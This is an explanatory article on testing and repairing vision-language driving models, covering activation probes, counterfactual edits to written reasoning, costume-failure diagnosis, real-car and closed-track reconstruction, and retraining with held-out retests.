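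The researchers made CARLA images that were identical except for one detail, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way the pedestrian was walking. They tested five VLMs, one of them in two versions, all small enough to be candidates for a car's onboard computer. For most questions, they trained a probe on 400 images per answer and tested it on 50 per answer from a different town. The table compares some of the VLMs' own answers with those of probes on their last layer. The object was 5 metres away, or 10 metres for the question about the side of the road. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

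| Question | VLM | VLM's accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian ahead? | InternVL3.5 | 87.0% | 94.8% |
| Which of the truck's blinkers is on? | InternVL3.5 | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| Which side of the road is the pedestrian on? | DriveFusionQA | 63.0% | 99.0% |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | Qwen3-VL | 45.0% | 60.5% |

InternVL3.5 did no better than guessing on the blinkers, although a probe could read the answer from its last layer almost every time. This is a clear cognitive failure, as is the result for DriveFusionQA, which had extra training on driving questions. The result for walking direction is closer to a perceptual failure, because even the probe did poorly. This weakness matters because a car should respond differently to someone walking towards the lane than to someone walking away.

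Probes detected a pedestrian almost perfectly at up to 20 metres but less reliably at 30 to 50 metres. At 30 metres, a pedestrian covered about 49 by 92 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image. A tester who finds that a VLM misses a costumed person at 40 metres should therefore check that it can detect a plainly dressed person at the same distance.

A probe may find information that the VLM never uses. To check for this, Theodoridis and colleagues had each VLM describe images while they pushed its activations in the direction the probe had learned. Pushing towards "no person" removed the pedestrian from 94–100% of the usable descriptions, so the VLMs seem to use that information. These rates are slightly inflated, because the researchers tried five strengths for each image and counted a success if any worked. In DriveFusionQA, pushing from one pedestrian to two changed only 3 of 38 descriptions, even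 though a probe could read the number of pedestrians well.

Low probe accuracy doesn't prove that the information is missing either, since a more complex classifier might find it. Some cognitive failures may also come from the answer format. A VLM that has to answer "Two" may assign part of the probability to a fragment such as "tw", so that a wrong answer ends up with the highest probability. This would not affect a model that outputs a path. None of these VLMs drove a car, but Cercola and colleagues found a similar gap in Alpamayo 1.5, whose path often ran into obstacles that a simple classifier could detect from the model's internal data.

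### Testing whether the written reason controls the path

A VLA that writes down its reasons seems to offer an easier way to explain a failure. But the text is useful as an explanation only if it affects the path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* tests this in AutoVLA, Orion, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers kept the images the same, changed the model's written reason, and had the model plan again. They made five changes:

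- deleting the text;
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length;
- rewriting the decision, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left";
- negating the decision with a fixed template, so that stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the path is clear;
- swapping in a decision from another scene.

A model might react to any new wording, so the researchers also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning. They then calculated:

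effect = shift in the path after the change − shift in the path after the paraphrase

Each shift is the average distance between the new path and the original one. If rewriting a decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is the difference, 0.6 metres. For scale, the researchers also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. All figures in the table are in metres. Orion's figures come from a different set of scenes, where AutoVLA showed much the same pattern as in the table.

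| Model | Deleted | Filler | Rewritten | Negated | Swapped | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Orion | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and Orion reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to text with the wrong decision. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning, but its largest effect was only about a fifth of that of blanking the cameras. Rewriting its decision moved the end of the path by about 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did. That is more than enough for a small adjustment within a lane, but very little for a change from stopping to driving on.

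If the cameras show a pedestrian and someone changes the text to say that the road is clear, a safe model should ignore the text. A weak effect on the path is therefore not always a fault, but it does mean that a tester can't rely on the text to explain a collision.

The researchers also checked whether the path in unedited outputs ended on the side named in the text. The two matched in 66 of 74 cases for AutoVLA. They matched in 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, which is about the rate expected by chance. Bends in the road may explain some of the mismatches, since a car that nudges left can still end up on the right if the road curves right. AutoVLA's good result doesn't show that its text controls its path, because the navigation instruction it receives could influence both.

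Finally, they erased the object that the model's text gave as the reason for the car's path, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo 1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA. The new text no longer mentioned the missing object, but the new path did not always match the text. The researchers don't report how often the two disagreed. These results suggest that the text is fairly good evidence of what the model detected but poor evidence of why the car moved as it did.

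### A hypothetical costume failure

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a car driven by a VLA stops for a pedestrian in a dark coat in 19 of 20 rollouts, but in only 8 of 20 when the same pedestrian wears a bear costume. The tester has repeated the result in new scenes and now wants to explain it.

The tester saves the camera frames from just before the car should brake, using the same car positions for the dark-coat and costume versions of the scene. They then erase the pedestrian from each frame and have the model plan again with the same random numbers. Erasing the pedestrian lengthens the planned path by 9 metres in the dark-coat version but by only 1 metre in the costume version, so the costumed pedestrian barely affects the model's plan.

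Next, the tester trains one probe to distinguish an empty crossing from one with a person or object on it, and a second to distinguish people from objects and animals of a similar size. The tester leaves costumes out of the training images because a probe trained on them could learn to recognise brown fur, which would show only that the costume is visible. On the costume frames, the first probe is right 96% of the time. The second classifies people in ordinary clothes correctly 97% of the time, but the costumed pedestrian only 55%. The model seems to detect something on the crossing without recognising it as a person.

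The second probe might work badly on any unfamiliar outfit, so the tester should also try it on one that the car does stop for, such as a long rain cape. If the probe fails on the cape too, its failure on the bear costume explains very little about why the car didn't stop for the costume.

The last step is to replace the written reason with "stop for the pedestrian on the crossing" and compare the effect with that of paraphrasing the original reason. If the car now plans to stop, correcting the model's recognition of the costume might be enough to prevent the collision. If the path hardly changes, the text has little effect on braking, and teaching the model to write better reasons would probably not prevent the collision.

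Other results would point to other faults:

| Can a probe detect something there? | Can a probe tell it is a person? | What the model writes | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | The road is clear | It missed the person |
| Yes | No | An animal or statue is ahead | It misjudged the person, a perceptual failure |
| Yes | Yes | An animal or statue is ahead | It misjudged the person, a cognitive failure |
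| Yes | Yes | A pedestrian is crossing | It recognised the person and did not act |

### Rebuilding simulated failures in a real car

All of this evidence would still come from simulated images, and the model might recognise a real bear costume. Rebuilding the scene with real people and objects is one way to check. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* does this with ISU-Test, a tool for testing VLMs that monitor the inside of a car. The paper doesn't cover streets or driving, but its method of confirming failures would also work for a pedestrian.

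ISU-Test renders a car interior and varies features such as the driver's seat belt, a phone, luggage, a child seat and the lighting. The VLM answers questions about 12 features. A genetic algorithm searches for scenes that produce wrong answers and differ from those it has already tried. The table compares ISU-Test's failure rates with those of random testing, first counting any wrong answer and then only more serious failures. A failure counted as more serious if the VLM lost about a fifth of the available marks. Items such as seat belts and child seats were worth twice as much as the driver's emotion or a cola can.

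| VLM | Any error, search | Any error, random | Serious, search | Serious, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2% | 71.7% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 38.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| MoonDream2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BMW prototype | 66.5% | 37.2% | 20.8% | 5.7% |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 61.7% | 30.0% | 14.2% | 2.3% |

The researchers' headline figure, a failure rate up to ten times higher than with random testing, comes from Gemini's serious failures. When all errors are counted, the search found at most about twice as many as random testing. MoonDream2 failed every random test, so the search could not raise its failure rate.

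The researchers then rebuilt 53 randomly chosen scenes in a real vehicle, including scenes where the lighter BMW prototype had passed. Three volunteers played the drivers and a doll played the baby. The work took up to six hours. Three reviewers judged by majority vote that all 53 photographs showed the same scenes as their simulated versions. The prototype then processed each image three times, and the researchers used its most common answer for each feature.

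The real and simulated answers agreed 89% of the time, but this figure includes features that the prototype got right in both images, so it doesn't measure how many of the simulated failures were real. Suppose the prototype had answered 6% of questions wrongly in simulation and an unrelated 6% wrongly in the real car. Agreement would still be about 89% (0.94² + 0.06²), even though only 6% of the simulated failures would have recurred. A better measure is the share of simulated failures that also occur in the real scene, reported next to the failure rate in real versions of scenes that the VLM passed in simulation.

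Agreement also varied by feature. Only about 2% of answers differed for features such as emotion, gender and whether there was a phone, but answers differed more often for luggage behind the front seats. Reporting each garment separately would make sense for clothing, because a simulator may render a plain coat well but reflective strips badly.

### Testing a garment on a closed track

A photograph can confirm that the model misjudges the costume, but confirming that it fails to stop requires a moving car. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a fairly simple test in an empty car park. A rope pulls a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board out from behind a parked vehicle as a van approaches. The model controls the van's speed, and a safety driver can brake. The test did not vary clothing or lighting, so it would need a few additions to test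 a garment.

The dummy should have moving legs, because a costume may cause trouble partly by hiding how a person walks. The same dummy should wear every outfit and follow the same path at the same speed. A bear costume makes the dummy bulkier, so one of the ordinary outfits should be a thick coat of about the same size. If the car also uses radar, the tester should check that the costume doesn't change the dummy's radar reflection much.

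The tester should measure the light at the crossing and test each outfit in daylight, under street lighting, and in the dark with the same headlight setting, because the IIHS tests showed that a single lighting level is not enough.

Test speeds should leave the car enough room to stop. The model on the van took about 0.8 seconds to produce each plan. Adding this delay to the 0.7-second limit for hard braking at 40 km/h gives about 1.5 seconds. The tester could start at a speed where the car always stops for plain clothes, rather than at the car's limit as ADAC did, then increase the speed in steps and test both outfits at each step.

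Five runs per outfit are too few unless the effect is very large. With so few runs, Fisher's exact test, which compares two separate groups, gives a p-value below 0.05 only if one outfit causes at least four more failures than the other. With ten runs each, seven failures against one gives p ≈ 0.02. The tester should alternate the outfits so that changes in daylight or brake temperature affect both equally.

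The main control is a set of runs with the dummy in plain clothes, and runs without a dummy show whether the car brakes for the parked vehicle alone. A safety driver who expects the costume to cause a failure may also skew the results by braking earlier, so that a run in which the car would have stopped late is recorded as a failure. A fixed rule, such as automatic braking at a set distance, would apply equally to both outfits.

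### Repairing the model

The van test was the last stage of a study on making driving models cope better with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. The researchers reconstructed 140 recorded street scenes, added the vehicle and the pedestrian to each, and made a matched version with the vehicle but no pedestrian. They used 100 scenes for training, 20 for choosing between versions of the model, and 20 only for a final test.

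Each round of their retraining loop works as follows:

1. The software generates new pairs of scenes, 500 in the first round and 400 in each later one.
2. A rule-based program drives through both versions. It slows down before the parked vehicle in both, but brakes further only if the pedestrian appears.
3. The model trains on these drives, mixed with a larger amount of ordinary driving data.
4. The researchers test the result and keep it only if it avoids more collisions without much needless braking or much loss of accuracy in ordinary driving.
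5. The failure rate at each level of difficulty determines how many new scenes the next round will have at that level.

If a model fails in 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of scenes at the four levels, the next 400 scenes are split in the same proportions, into 160, 120, 80 and 40. For ReCogDrive, one of the two VLAs in the study, this method raised the share of planned paths that avoided the pedestrian to 75.1%, compared with 69.1% after the same amount of training with scenes split equally among the levels.

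After five rounds, the share had risen from 26.1% to 57.9% for AutoVLA and from 39.0% to 76.5% for ReCogDrive, but most of the gain came from the models learning to slow down before the parked vehicle. When the pedestrian appeared, AutoVLA shortened its path in response in 11.5% of pairs, up from 9.0%, and ReCogDrive did so in 18.5%, up from 4.5%. Slowing down near parked vehicles is sensible, but a similar repair for the bear costume might teach a model to slow down at crossings without helping it recognise the person.

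These tests were open-loop. The closed-loop results in the table were quite different. Progress is the distance the car covered in scenes without a pedestrian, relative to the rule-based program.

| Model | Training | Hit the pedestrian | Passed safely | Progress without a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Original model | 35.6% | 59.5% | 94.8% |
| AutoVLA | Open-loop repair | 74.9% | 22.7% | 97.8% |
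| AutoVLA | Closed-loop repair added | 12.3% | 78.5% | 91.5% |
| ReCogDrive | Original model | 43.6% | 15.3% | 74.7% |
| ReCogDrive | Open-loop repair | 9.8% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| ReCogDrive | Closed-loop repair added | 4.9% | 85.9% | 95.4% |

The open-loop repair improved AutoVLA's planned paths but more than doubled its collision rate when it actually drove. Two more rounds of training, on situations the model reached through its own driving, corrected this.

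The ranking changed again on the track. The original ReCogDrive passed the dummy safely in 1 of 5 runs, the open-loop repair in 4 of 5, and the closed-loop repair, the best version in simulation, in only 2 of 5. The improvement from 1 to 4 is encouraging, but with so few runs, p ≈ 0.21. The track results don't show which version is safer, and they don't strongly support the simulator's ranking.

### Retesting after the repair

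A repaired model could pass the hazard test by braking for everything, so a pass can be misleading. Before any repair, LAW, a planner without a language model, never hit a pedestrian in the closed-loop tests, but it covered only about 4% of the expected distance, with or without a pedestrian.

Training can produce the same problem. When the researchers left the scenes without a pedestrian out of ReCogDrive's training, the share of planned paths that avoided the pedestrian rose from 75.1% to 94.4%, the highest of any version of the model. But its progress in scenes without a pedestrian fell from 66.9% to 22.4%, and the share of pairs in which it braked more when a pedestrian appeared fell from 16.5% to 3.5%.

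The needless-braking score rose only from 0.3% to 5.0%, still within the researchers' limit of 10%. The score covers just the first half second of each plan, so it missed much of the change. A tester should therefore also measure how far the car travels in scenes where it has no reason to stop.

Repair can damage ordinary driving in other ways. ReCogDrive's planning error on normal recorded drives rose by 41.3% when the training mix contained no ordinary driving data, but by only 5.4% when such data made up 80% of the mix.

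The final test used new streets but the same kind of hazard, so it could not show whether the repair would help with a different one. This matters for clothing because a model trained on one bear costume may learn only that costume. Before starting the repair, the tester should set aside some garments and streets. With 20 garments, the tester could use 12 for training, 4 for choosing between versions of the model, and 4 for the final test.

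For the bear costume, the final test might include these scenes:

| Scene | Correct response | What a bad result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Bear costume on a new street, crossing | Stop | The model learned the training streets |
| Unseen costume, crossing | Stop | It learned one costume |
| Plain clothes, crossing | Stop | The repair damaged a skill it already had |
| Bear costume, standing on the pavement | Drive on | It brakes whenever it detects the costume |
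| Empty crossing | Drive on | It brakes at every crossing |
| Ordinary recorded drives | Drive as before | It got worse at normal driving |

The tester should also run the original model through the same tests with the same seeds. Rerunning only the scenes where it failed would make the repair look better than it is, because some of those failures were partly due to chance. If the repaired model does badly on the unseen costumes and the tester retrains it in response, those costumes no longer count as unseen, and the final test needs new ones.
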